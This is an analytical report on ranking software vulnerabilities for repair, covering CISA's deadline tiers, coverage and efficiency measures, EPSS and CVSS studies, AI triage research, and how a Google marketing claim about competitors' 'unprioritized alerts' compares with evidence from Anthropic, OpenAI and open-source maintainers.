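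The manager who runs a service usually knows best how much harm an outage or a leak would do. But the manager of the reporting server may not know that it can be reached from the public server, and a manager with a product to ship has a reason to play down anything that would interrupt the work. The security team should therefore be able to raise a rating, and somebody senior to both should settle disputes. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, also recommends recording the inputs behind each deadline so that people can explain it later.

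Software can draft the ratings. The monitoring company Datadog uses traffic, dependencies between services and past incidents to infer which systems are critical, according to DePinto and Wang. This will catch services that everyone forgot to rate, but it could easily underrate a backup store that nobody touches for months, even though the backups may contain all the customer data in the live database.

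### When the order has to change

CISA's deadlines change as the facts change. If criminals start using the photo-library flaw and CISA adds it to the KEV list, the public server still has a three-day limit but also needs forensic triage. The warehouse server's deadline drops from 60 days to 3, also with forensic triage, even though it is still cut off from the internet. That looks excessive for a server that holds stock photographs. CISA may be worried that an intruder could get in some other way and then use an automated attack to spread quickly. The factors Google names would give the shop much less reason to hurry.

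Changes can also lengthen a deadline. If the shop takes the reviews server offline while it prepares the update, the plugin's deadline goes from 3 days to 14. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, calculates that removing a machine from public exposure can move 76.7% of its CVEs to longer deadlines. The table implies a larger share, because every flaw outside the KEV list gets more time once the machine isn't exposed. Tenable may have counted only the flaws that drop to the next-upgrade tier.

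The directive tells agencies to count a machine as exposed if any one method finds that it is, even if another scanner disagrees. This is a good rule for other organisations too, since missing an exposed flaw could leave it open for months, which is worse than the unnecessary work caused by a false alarm.

The directive is less clear about when the deadline starts to run. According to the text posted by Red Sky Alliance, it starts when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV list or when the agency records it on a machine, whichever comes first. Under a literal reading, a flaw that an agency recorded 40 days ago would be overdue as soon as CISA listed it. CISA probably doesn't intend this, and it has been publishing separate due dates for KEV entries. A company that writes its own policy should state that a shortened deadline runs from the day of the change that shortened it.

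A monthly review is too slow for any of this. A three-day deadline would expire long before the next meeting. The team should recalculate a finding's place whenever one of these things happens:

- a machine becomes reachable from outside, or stops being reachable
- somebody reports an attack or publishes an exploit
- a simulated attack succeeds
- an account gains new permissions, or sensitive data moves to a different system
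- a repair closes an attack path

It is easy to forget that one repair can change the urgency of another. Once the shop has fixed the photo library on its public server, the known route to the reporting server is gone, and the reporting server's flaw becomes less urgent. If the team overlooks this, it might spend a weekend fixing that flaw for a reason that no longer exists.

Developers who switch tasks every time the list is reordered will finish fewer repairs. A practical compromise is to update the list continuously but let developers finish their current repair unless a new finding enters the three-day tier.

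### Findings that stay at the bottom

Findings at the bottom of a ranking may never be fixed, because new ones keep arriving above them. If a team can fix 100 findings a month and 110 more urgent ones arrive each month, it will never reach the rest. The effect is the same as deciding not to fix them, even though nobody made that decision.

CISA's last tier, "fix on system upgrade," means repairing the flaw when the machine next has a scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. If nobody has scheduled one, there's no deadline. The agency that could defer 60% of its vulnerabilities might fix most of them within a year or still have them after five years.

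Old flaws can become urgent. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that a batch of KEV additions in August 2026 included CVE-2019-1068, a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, and CVE-2015-3246, a flaw in a Linux library that only someone already on the machine can exploit. CISA gave agencies three days to fix the first and two weeks to fix the second, which had received its CVE number about eleven years earlier. An organisation that had dropped these findings from its records would have spent part of that time working out which machines were affected.

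Deferred findings should therefore stay on record with an owner, a reason for the delay and a review date. Netzer recommends keeping them visible for planning and audits, and Wiz's Posture Issues serve a similar purpose. A fixed date is safer than waiting for an upgrade, so the shop might review the reporting server's findings at the next planned rebuild or in six months, whichever comes first.

The owner should also be able to close a deferred finding without a patch. Retiring the machine counts as a repair under CISA's directive, but guidance differs on reducing its exposure. SEI's *Enumerating Action Priority*, part of the documentation for the method behind CISA's table, suggests that if a protective measure is enough to move a flaw into the "defer" category, the organisation may not need the patch when it arrives. Under CISA's directive, taking a machine off the internet only postpones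 the deadline. This stricter rule is better for any protection that depends on a firewall setting, since someone can quickly undo it.

Routine updating is the easiest way to deal with most of the backlog. One new version of a library can remove dozens of minor findings without anyone ranking them. Google Cloud recommends updating software components on a regular schedule because an emergency patch is less likely to break something if the company is already running a recent version. Updates won't fix flaws in the company's own code, which need a developer. A team could reserve perhaps a tenth of each month for the oldest of these flaws, whatever their rank.

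Google Cloud also suggests that a company track its number of exceptions, meaning findings it has allowed to miss their deadlines. If that number rises every month, the company should add people, retire some systems or admit that its deadlines are unrealistic.

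## Measuring whether the ranking is right

A ranking predicts which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, so a company can check it against the attacks that follow. **Coverage** is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that were in the ranking's urgent group. **Efficiency** is the share of the urgent group that attackers exploited. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* describes these as the statistical measures recall and precision, under names that suit security teams. Empirical Security also measures **effort**, the share of all vulnerabilities that a method marks as urgent.

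A shorter list isn't necessarily better on either measure. A tool that deleted nine out of ten findings at random would also lose about 90% of the flaws that matter, and the remaining list would be no more efficient than the original.

### Two rankings of 10,000 findings

Suppose a company has 10,000 findings and attackers will exploit 23 of them, which matches the 0.23% rate in Google's own study of CVEs. The company tries two ranking methods (all the results are invented):

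| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings marked urgent | 500 | 4,000 |
| Exploited findings among them | 18 | 20 |
| Coverage | 78% | 87% |
| Efficiency | 3.6% | 0.5% |

Both methods beat chance, since a random 500 findings would include about one that attackers exploit, and a random 4,000 would include about nine. Which method is better depends on how many repairs the team can finish before the attacks begin. The next table assumes that the team repairs the urgent group first, in random order, and then everything else, also in random order.

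| Repairs finished in time | Exploited flaws fixed with A (average) | Exploited flaws fixed with B (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 18.0 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 19.8 | 20.0 |

Method A is far better for a small team, even though its coverage is lower. Method B's coverage is higher only at almost 4,000 repairs, and then only slightly. The comparison would change if method B also sorted its 4,000 findings well, so a buyer should ask for coverage at several list lengths.

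B catches two more exploited flaws than A but requires 3,500 more repairs than A's 500. At $200 per repair, that is $350,000 for each additional exploited flaw caught. A bank might pay this, but the online shop couldn't. If an agent like CodeMender cut the cost to $20 per repair, each additional catch would cost $35,000. A long list would then seem much more reasonable, provided developers had time to approve all the patches.

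These measures also give every exploited flaw equal weight. Missing a flaw in the shop's login page is much worse than missing one in its reviews plugin, so a company should calculate coverage separately for its most important systems.

### Replaying past attacks

A buyer can test a ranking by choosing a past date and having the tool rank the findings that were open then, using only what people knew that day. The urgent group should contain as many findings as the team can repair. The buyer then counts how many of the flaws that attackers later exploited were in that group.

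Later information can easily get into the test by accident. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2025-68613, published on 19 December 2025. A week later its CVSS score was 9.9, but after 30 days the score the paper used was 8.8, because the US National Vulnerability Database had added its own assessment. Over the same period, the flaw's estimated chance of exploitation rose from 3.5% to 63.8%. CISA added it to the KEV list in March. Using the March scores to replay a December decision would test the ranking with information that wasn't available in December.

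AI models make this harder, because the training data of a model trained after the chosen date may include reports of the attacks. *ThreatLens* (Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues, 2026) removed CVE numbers and exact dates from the text it gave its models so that they couldn't simply recall what happened. A buyer can't do this inside a vendor's product, but can limit the test to attacks that became public after the model's training data ends.

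The buyer also needs a copy of Wiz's Security Graph from the chosen date, because the ranking depends on which machines were exposed then, and today's graph may be quite different. A company without saved copies can store today's ranking and check it in six months.

A replay also needs a sensible definition of a miss. If criminals attack the photo library at other retailers, both of the shop's copies contain an exploited vulnerability, but a ranking that lowered the isolated warehouse copy may still have been right. The test should count a copy as a miss only if an attacker could have reached it, and somebody other than the vendor should decide whether an attacker could.

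A replay can't cover most private code, so that needs other tests.

### Sampling the findings that were ranked lower

Reviewing a random sample of lowered findings takes little work, but it can't measure coverage directly because exploited flaws are so rare. Method A left five exploited flaws among 9,500 lowered findings. A random sample of 300 would have about a 15% chance of including at least one, and reviewers would have to read roughly 4,300 to raise that chance to 95%.

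Checking the reasons for each low ranking is more useful, such as whether the server was really cut off from the internet or its account really had no access to customer data. If reviewers find that 6 of 300 findings were lowered for a false reason, about 190 of the 9,500 probably were. Most of these mistakes will never lead to an attack, but they show where the map or the AI triage is unreliable. Reviewers should reach their own answer before seeing the tool's explanation, since a fluent explanation could easily persuade them.

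### Having a separate team attack the system

The company can also hire people to break in without showing them the ranking, then check where each weakness they used stood in the list. Suppose they use eight weaknesses to reach the shop's order database. The ranking had marked five as urgent and lowered two, and no scanner had found the last one. The two lowered weaknesses are ranking errors, while the missed one is a scanning error that better ranking wouldn't have fixed.

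Some of the attacks should start from an ordinary employee's account, because a reachability check tends to rank internal flaws lower. The team should also work independently of Wiz's Red Agent, because if both use the same model and methods, they may overlook the same routes.

Even a skilled team will find only a few ways in, so the results are more useful for finding serious mistakes than for calculating how often the ranking is right. To get a larger sample, the company could plant flaws in a copy of the system, including some in private code, and see where the tool ranks them.

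### How well exploit-prediction scores do

The best-studied alternative to CVSS is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free daily estimate of the chance that somebody will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Empirical Security, whose staff help build EPSS, compared version 4 with the common policy of fixing everything that CVSS scores at 7 or higher. They checked both against exploitation recorded over the following 30 days:

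| | CVSS 7 or higher | EPSS version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 50.7% | 6% |
| Coverage | 74.6% | about the same |
| Efficiency | 6% | 47% |

A team following the CVSS policy has to fix half of the CVEs to catch three quarters of the exploited ones, which is only about 1.5 times better than picking CVEs at random. With EPSS, the team can catch the same share by fixing an eighth as many.

Martinuz and Ceravolo of the University of Milan ran a harder test and got much weaker results. They reconstructed each CVE's scores as of 30 days after publication, removed CVEs already on CISA's KEV list, and used each method to select 5% of the rest. Then they checked which CVEs CISA added to the list in the following 180 days.

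| CVEs published | Later KEV entries | EPSS caught | CVSS caught | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 5 (13%) | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 (27%) | 4 (36%) | 6 |

EPSS's efficiency in the 2025 group was 0.83%, far below 47%. Most of the difference probably comes from what each study counts as exploitation. Empirical Security has evidence of attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, including old ones that attackers presumably use repeatedly. Martinuz and Ceravolo counted only new additions to a short official list. Their test also left out the fastest attacks, because 92 CVEs from the 2025 group were already on the list before the 30 days ended. Buyers can learn little from a vendor's coverage figure unless they know which attacks it counts.

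CVSS's apparent win in early 2026 depends too much on how ties were broken to support any conclusion. Of the 758 flaws selected by CVSS score, 589 came from a large group tied at 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo took the oldest of these first. Other selections from the same group would have caught anywhere from one to five of the 11 exploited flaws. For 2025, even the best possible selection would have caught only nine exploited flaws, so EPSS's lead there is more solid.

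*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of EPSS. It looked up the monthly EPSS scores of all 1,226 CVEs then on CISA's list. Only 19.9% had reached a score of 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score. The missing scores are a limitation, but the 0.5 threshold is too strict for judging a ranking, because a CVE with a low probability can still rank above most others. CVE-2025-68613, for example, was in EPSS's top 5% with a score of 0.035. The paper's scores also predate EPSS version 4.

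The same study compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found almost no agreement among them. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in all four top-100 lists. So a company that switches scoring systems will get a very different queue, even if both vendors say they rank by risk.

Combining several kinds of evidence may work better. Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues built weekly lists of CVEs and trained models to predict which would join CISA's list within 30 days. Their best model placed 80.0% of the CVEs that did join in its weekly top 20, compared with 24.7% for EPSS and 19.3% for CVSS. This simple statistical model used EPSS, CVSS, security advisories, public exploits and the age of each flaw, and it outperformed a larger neural network that took the evidence as text.

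The 80% figure would almost certainly be lower in practice. The researchers kept every CVE that later joined the list but only about 50 others for each one, so a typical week had 510 candidates. A real team faces hundreds of thousands of published CVEs, although it can ignore those in software it doesn't use. The comparison between methods is more informative than the percentage because every method ranked the same candidates.

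The researchers also tested a fixed, hand-written rule that combined EPSS, CVSS, advisories and public exploits. It caught 19.0%, which was worse than EPSS alone. Combining good signals using guessed weights can evidently make a ranking worse, so a company that adopts something like Mandiant's sample formula should test the weights first.

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced version 5 for 15 June 2026 and reported that EPSS's ranking score rose from 0.514 to 0.633, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025. The announcement doesn't give the corresponding coverage or efficiency, and Martinuz and Ceravolo's test covers only version 4.

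### How well AI triage does

Research on AI triage mostly measures how well it removes false positives, and reported reductions are large. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested several techniques at the Chinese technology company Tencent, and the best removed 94% to 98% of false positives. In *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025), adding a language model to the code scanner Semgrep cut false positives from 225 to 20.

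The buyer needs to know how many real vulnerabilities a tool keeps, as well as how many false positives it removes, because a tool that dismissed every finding would remove 100% of the false positives. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that some industrial systems remove most false alarms while keeping nearly all the real bugs, but that general-purpose coding agents risk suppressing real vulnerabilities too.

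AI models seem less reliable at judging urgency. *FORGE* (2026) describes an experiment by Al Haddad and colleagues in which language models answered the kinds of questions behind CISA's deadline table. The models consistently over-predicted and agreed poorly with experts. A team that let such a model set its deadlines could end up with far too many urgent findings.

There is also little evidence on whether language models can beat EPSS. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) reviews 23 studies and finds that few report calibration, meaning whether flaws given a 10% chance of exploitation are exploited about one time in ten. It also points out that a model that reproduces published CVSS scores has learned how the scoring works, but isn't necessarily a better judge of severity than a human analyst.

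### What Google has published about its own ranking

Google's launch post for AI Threat Defense promises to "prioritize the most significant threats". As of early December 2026, Google doesn't appear to have published coverage, efficiency or error rates for the ranking, and there don't appear to be any public customer results or independent tests that measure it.

The most striking customer figure concerns how quickly vulnerabilities are found, not how well they are ranked. Ivan Fontarensky, a technology chief at the defence and technology company Thales, said in a statement published by Help Net Security that an early evaluation of CodeMender showed the "potential" to cut vulnerability discovery time by over 95%. Finding flaws faster makes the list longer, which increases the need for a good ranking but doesn't show that Google has one. Thales also supplies threat intelligence for one of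 Google's network security products, so it isn't a disinterested customer.

Google's other results are mostly about discovery too. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes an internal Mandiant tool that found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days during an investigation into stolen code. Scan for Good, a Google DeepMind and Wiz project for organisations with few security staff, helped more than 50 of them find and fix critical exposures in its first month. Neither result shows how many dangerous findings were ranked too low.

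Google has published more about the problem of false positives than about its own performance on it. Betz and Shah (2026) wrote in June that naive AI code scanning gives true-positive rates under 7%, so more than 93% of its reports are wrong. Google built Mantis to fix this. Some of its agents look for flaws, others remove duplicates and criticize the findings, and a sandbox tests the attacks. Betz and Shah say that Mantis reduces token overhead by more than 85%, but they don't give its true-positive rate. Outsiders can measure Mantis's core skills, which Google has released as open source, but the version Google runs internally is more complete.

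The closest thing to a coverage figure is for Google Threat Intelligence's Risk Rating, whose High-risk group had 53% coverage for about 3% effort in 2026, with an efficiency of around 4%. EPSS had lower coverage (40%) for more effort (5%) in 2025, but the two studies count different attacks, and some of Google's ratings may date from after the attacks began. Google's figure also excludes Wiz's information about a customer's own systems.

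Google has had little time to test the complete product. Montenegro and Ashley expected early deployments to give the first indication of whether its parts work together. A customer who saved a ranking on launch day and waited 180 days, as Martinuz and Ceravolo did, would have finished the test on 23 November. The lack of results is harder to excuse for the older parts. Wiz was ranking customers' findings well before the launch, and Betz says that Google tracks every vulnerability in its own software from discovery to resolution. If Google kept its old rankings, it could compare them with the flaws that attackers later used.

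## Where the alert-overload criticism came from

The criticism began as one sentence in the launch post. deSouza wrote that other model providers simply hand security teams a "massive, unprioritized list of AI-generated alerts", while Google delivers prioritized fixes. deSouza didn't name a company, a product or a dissatisfied customer, and Google has published no measurements of its own ranking.

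Most readers would think of Anthropic and OpenAI, since both had launched security efforts in the previous two months. In July, deSouza repeated the pitch in a table, where the scanning stage "replaces massive alert lists" with context-based checks. He named no rival there either, and the phrase could equally refer to older scanners.

OpenAI had already made this complaint about its competitors in March, when it released its code-scanning agent. *Codex Security now in research preview* told customers that most AI security tools "simply flag low-impact findings and false positives" and leave security teams to sort them out. OpenAI promised high-confidence findings with fixes attached. By May, Google was making the same complaint about model providers in general, a group that includes OpenAI. Both statements are advertising, and neither company backed its complaint with data about anyone else's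 tool.

### How the coverage changed it

The Decoder stayed fairly close to the original. It presented the contrast as deSouza's opinion and didn't apply it to a specific rival, but it dropped the word "unprioritized", so its version contrasts the long lists others supply with Google's finished fixes. The article mentions Mythos elsewhere, but only as an example of how quickly AI now finds flaws.

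The news site NewsBytes applied Google's contrast to Mythos and Daybreak by name. In a second item, it said the tools had drawn criticism for overwhelming security teams, but it didn't name a critic. The only critic was probably Google, and the new wording makes a competitor's sales claim read like the experience of customers, which is a much bigger change than adding two product names.

The CSR Journal's *Google Introduces AI Threat Defense To Compete With Anthropic Mythos And OpenAI Daybreak* described the flood of alerts as a problem Google had identified in current AI security systems. It explained that Mythos and Daybreak can find many vulnerabilities at once, not all of which pose a real risk. This is also true of practically every other scanner, including the ones Google sells.

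Financial Express argued that Google's product has an edge, partly because it prioritizes threats "instead of simply flooding security teams with alerts". The wording suggests that the other two products flood teams with alerts, but the article gives no example of either doing so. It also says Daybreak covers patch validation and repair, so Daybreak appears to do more than list vulnerabilities.

Montenegro and Ashley said the two labs leave integration to customers, but they reported no complaints from overwhelmed teams. They also left open whether buyers might prefer the labs' flexibility to Google's ready-made system.

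There was already some support for their version. Two weeks before Google's launch, Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, which had early access to Mythos, described the extra work it involved in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). Meyers and his team spent a weekend working out how to use the model before they looked for any bugs, and they had to build "a whole methodology" around it. That work was setting the tool up, not reading through its results.

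### Three claims that need different evidence

By the end of May, the coverage had run together three claims that are easy to mistake for one another.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The tools produce many findings | Counts for one company or one codebase, before and after checking | A total for all users together |
| The findings are unranked | The output itself, showing whether it has severity ratings or any order | The length of the list |
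| Security teams have complained of being overwhelmed | A named team, a date, the tool it used and the work it couldn't keep up with | A competitor's account of what customers feel |

None of these claims implies the others. A list's length doesn't determine how well it is sorted, and even a well-sorted list can overwhelm a team if too many of the findings at the top are urgent.

The first claim is the easiest to support. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published five days before Google's launch, Mythos had reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source software. The scans covered more than 1,000 projects, so the average was at most about 23 per project. The burden on each team depends on how unevenly the findings are spread and how many are confirmed.

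The second claim also depends on what "unprioritized" means. A tool that labels each finding critical, high, medium or low does rank them to some extent, though Google could fairly reply that a severity label alone isn't a priority. That reply is a much weaker claim than the headline criticism that customers get no ranking at all.

### How findings became alerts

deSouza's choice of the word "alerts" made the confusion worse. Elsewhere in the same launch post, deSouza describes Wiz sorting "a raw list of model findings", which is the more accurate term. Financial Express then brought in "alert fatigue", the problem of thousands of minor warnings burying a real attack.

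Alert fatigue mainly affects security operations centres (SOCs), where analysts watch running systems for intruders. Vulnerability findings usually go to different people and stay open until somebody fixes or removes the code. The online shop could halve its alerts by tuning its monitoring software and still have just as many vulnerabilities.

Statistics about SOC alerts therefore can't support the criticism of Mythos and Daybreak, even when the alerts involve AI. One such statistic comes from The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), an analysis of about 16.9 million SOC alerts. About 73,000 of them were related to AI. Of those, 94.1% were noise and only 0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts, were real attacks.

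The 94% figure refers to alerts from monitoring software that reacted to employees' ordinary use of AI, such as a coding agent opening a command line or reading stored passwords. Shortening it to "94% of AI alerts are noise" would be misleading, because the alerts were not reports of vulnerabilities that an AI model had found. They made up 0.43% of all the alerts in the analysis, though the number was growing fast.

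### Complaints from before the launch

Named people complained about AI-generated vulnerability reports before 27 May 2026. Most of them maintain open-source software and were describing reports from all over the world.

In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (March 2026), Christopher Robinson, the technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and said some now get hundreds at once. Each can take a maintainer two to eight hours, so a hundred reports would take one person five to twenty full working weeks. Robinson attributed the reports to people using AI, or having AI agents do the job for them, and many of these people couldn't answer follow-up questions.

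The Linux kernel has had a similar surge. In March, longtime kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau said its private security list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. That is more than a tenfold increase. Tarreau thought most of the reports were sound.

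On 17 May, ten days before Google's launch, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". The main problem was duplicate reports. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Torvalds blaming "different people finding the same things with the same tools". The list was private, so senders couldn't see that someone had already reported the same bug. Torvalds wanted people to report AI-found bugs openly and, ideally, include a patch. Neither Torvalds nor Tarreau blamed Anthropic or OpenAI.

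The complaint closest to Google's wording came from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source cloud software. In April 2026, CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* warned that serious vulnerabilities were arriving mixed in with low-quality reports, which made triage and prioritization very difficult. The complaint was about the lack of a useful order, but the reports came from many senders, and no single tool could have sorted them before they arrived.

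Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, has dealt with both the general increase in AI reports and a Mythos scan. In April, he said that worthless AI reports had stopped being a problem for curl, but that the growing number of good ones would make maintainers' overload worse, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). In May, he wrote that curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and that he was spending nearly all his time on them.

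In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by contrast, Stenberg describes a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of code that reported just five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities. He had expected a long list, and five "felt like nothing". His team accepted one as a low-severity flaw. Three were false positives and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. His criticism of Mythos was that it failed to live up to Anthropic's publicity. He also credited earlier scans by several AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes.

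One scan of an unusually well-tested program can't show what other users received. In the Reuters report, by contrast, an unnamed source said Mythos was uncovering hundreds to thousands of vulnerabilities "ranked low to moderate", and that banks were having to patch some within days instead of weeks. This is the best evidence from before the launch that a rival's tool was straining corporate teams. But the source described the findings as ranked, and the strain came from having to patch quickly.

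Microsoft was struggling too, though the public didn't know it yet. Burke (2026), in the ProPublica story *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, describes a recording of an internal meeting in mid-May. Mythos had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April alone, and a manager said it was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. Another manager, Hans Andersen, begged teams to clear their April bugs. The story came out well after Google's launch, so it can't have been the basis for the May coverage. The team it describes was falling behind on bugs that already had severity labels.

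Anthropic had itself admitted to part of the problem in its May update. It wrote that Mythos was adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem", and that some maintainers, whom it didn't name, had asked it to send reports more slowly. They wanted more time to design patches, which a better-sorted list wouldn't have given them.

No named security team appears to have complained publicly before 27 May that Mythos or Daybreak had produced an unranked list. This is weak evidence in the tools' favour, because few teams were in a position to complain. Anthropic had limited Mythos to its partners and about 40 other organisations, and Daybreak was only weeks old. Teams with early access also had good reason not to annoy the company that had granted it.

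The maintainers' complaints are weak evidence for Google's sales pitch. A company's security team requests its scans and knows which of its machines run the code, while curl's maintainers receive reports they didn't request and have no inventory of the billions of devices that use curl. Google's ranking relies on such an inventory, so it could help a company decide when to update curl but would do little for the maintainers who have to fix it.

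### Later criticism and the labs' response

Criticism that named Anthropic appeared after the launch. In June, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argued that AI labs were finding flaws faster than anyone could triage them. It cited Anthropic's count of 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to 281 projects, of which only 97 had been patched. That averages fewer than six reports per project, while curl was getting more than one a day from all sources. Anthropic's own reports were probably a small share of what most projects received, though some of the other senders may well have used Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

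The clearest complaint from a named recipient came in November. curl had joined a free Anthropic service that scans open-source code, and it received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he spread the reports out over several days to soften the impact on his team. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected the other four. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but too long and "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities, and he may reconsider taking part.

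This is fair criticism of an Anthropic tool for creating work, but Anthropic had ranked the findings. It rated one medium and the other 44 low, close to the team's own view that none was serious. The ratings didn't save much time, because the maintainers still checked all 45.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have replied publicly to deSouza's sentence, which named nobody. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked about the banks, but that was two weeks before the launch.

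On 22 June, OpenAI came closest to addressing the substance of the criticism, though it didn't mention Google. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), it announced a programme to help open-source maintainers and conceded that frontier models produce many false positives, which can add to an "already overwhelming backlog". In the programme, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and reassess its severity before a maintainer sees it. curl was among the first projects to join.

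## Testing the criticism against Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a broad security programme and sell a tool that scans a customer's own code. Anthropic's programme is Project Glasswing and its tool is Claude Security. OpenAI's are Daybreak and Codex Security. The most quoted numbers come from Glasswing, but the two scanning tools are much closer to what Google sells.

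### Glasswing's 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could fix their software before models with similar capabilities became widely available. Apple, Microsoft and Google were among these organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using the model. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that about 150 more organisations joined later.

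The partners scan their own code and mostly keep the results private. In the first month, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or the model considered high or critical. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, which is a long list, but only 400 were ranked high or critical. Its team thought the false-positive rate was lower than human testers'.

The total of 23,019 comes from Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects. By 22 May, Anthropic had these results:

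| Stage | Findings | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 | 27% |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 28% |
| Real | 1,587 | 91% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |

Of the 1,752 findings that people assessed, 165 were false, or about 9%. Another 493 were real but less serious than Mythos had estimated, which is 31% of the real ones. A team that reviewed only findings labeled high or critical would therefore have spent about three eighths of its reviews on false or overrated ones. The severity labels were mediocre, but still useful if the other 16,817 findings were mostly minor.

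The reviewers in this count looked only at findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, so the results don't show how many dangerous flaws it had rated medium or low. In the terms used for Google's ranking, the figures give some information about efficiency but none about coverage.

Anthropic also estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings, or 62.4%, would be confirmed as high or critical vulnerabilities. This assumes that the unassessed findings would be confirmed at the same rate as the assessed ones. Anthropic didn't explain how it chose which findings to assess first. If reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the estimate is too high.

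### What happens before a maintainer gets a report

Most of the 23,019 findings never reached anyone outside Anthropic and its reviewers. Six security firms do most of the checking. They reproduce each problem, reassess its severity and, if it is real, check for an existing fix and write a detailed report for the maintainers. The work is slow, and Anthropic said progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch vulnerabilities, because finding them has become much easier. High and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

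Anthropic also sends some findings without this review. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on the oss-security mailing list, gives the May total as 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's count, 1,129 reports, about seven in ten, had gone out unvetted at the maintainers' request.

Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, last updated on 2 November, shows how this has developed. Its figures cover all Claude models and all severity levels, so the rows on review aren't strictly comparable.

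| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without independent review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reports known to be patched has doubled from 6% to 12%, which is still low. More than 60% of reports still go out without an independent check. In May, Anthropic said maintainers had asked for these direct reports. It now gives such requests as only one reason for sending them and warns that the reports may contain false positives.

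The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of about seven and a half each. Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that each report takes two to eight hours to deal with, so an average project would need 15 to 60 hours. That is a burden for volunteers, but each project's list is far from the "massive" one that readers might expect from the total.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced before triage, which makes the dashboard easier to misread. The 37,966 candidates are therefore closer to a record of leads to investigate than to a list for a customer.

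Anthropic also counts a finding as a true positive if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainer won't fix it because the code isn't normally reachable. Google's reachability checks would rank many of those findings lower. A 94.2% true-positive rate is good evidence that Claude finds real mistakes in code, but weak evidence that those mistakes need urgent attention.

### Schneier's doubts and VulnCheck's audit

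In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities. He suspected something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

The low number of patches has ordinary explanations. Schneier was writing in early June, when many maintainers had received the reports only a few weeks earlier, and security researchers normally allow 90 days before publishing. Anthropic also said it was probably missing some patches released without a public notice. But Schneier was right that outsiders couldn't check most of the claims.

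Anthropic's public ledger is a partial answer. For each finding it intends to report, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the details, then releases the details once the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then check whether the two match. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding since it made the fingerprint, but it doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

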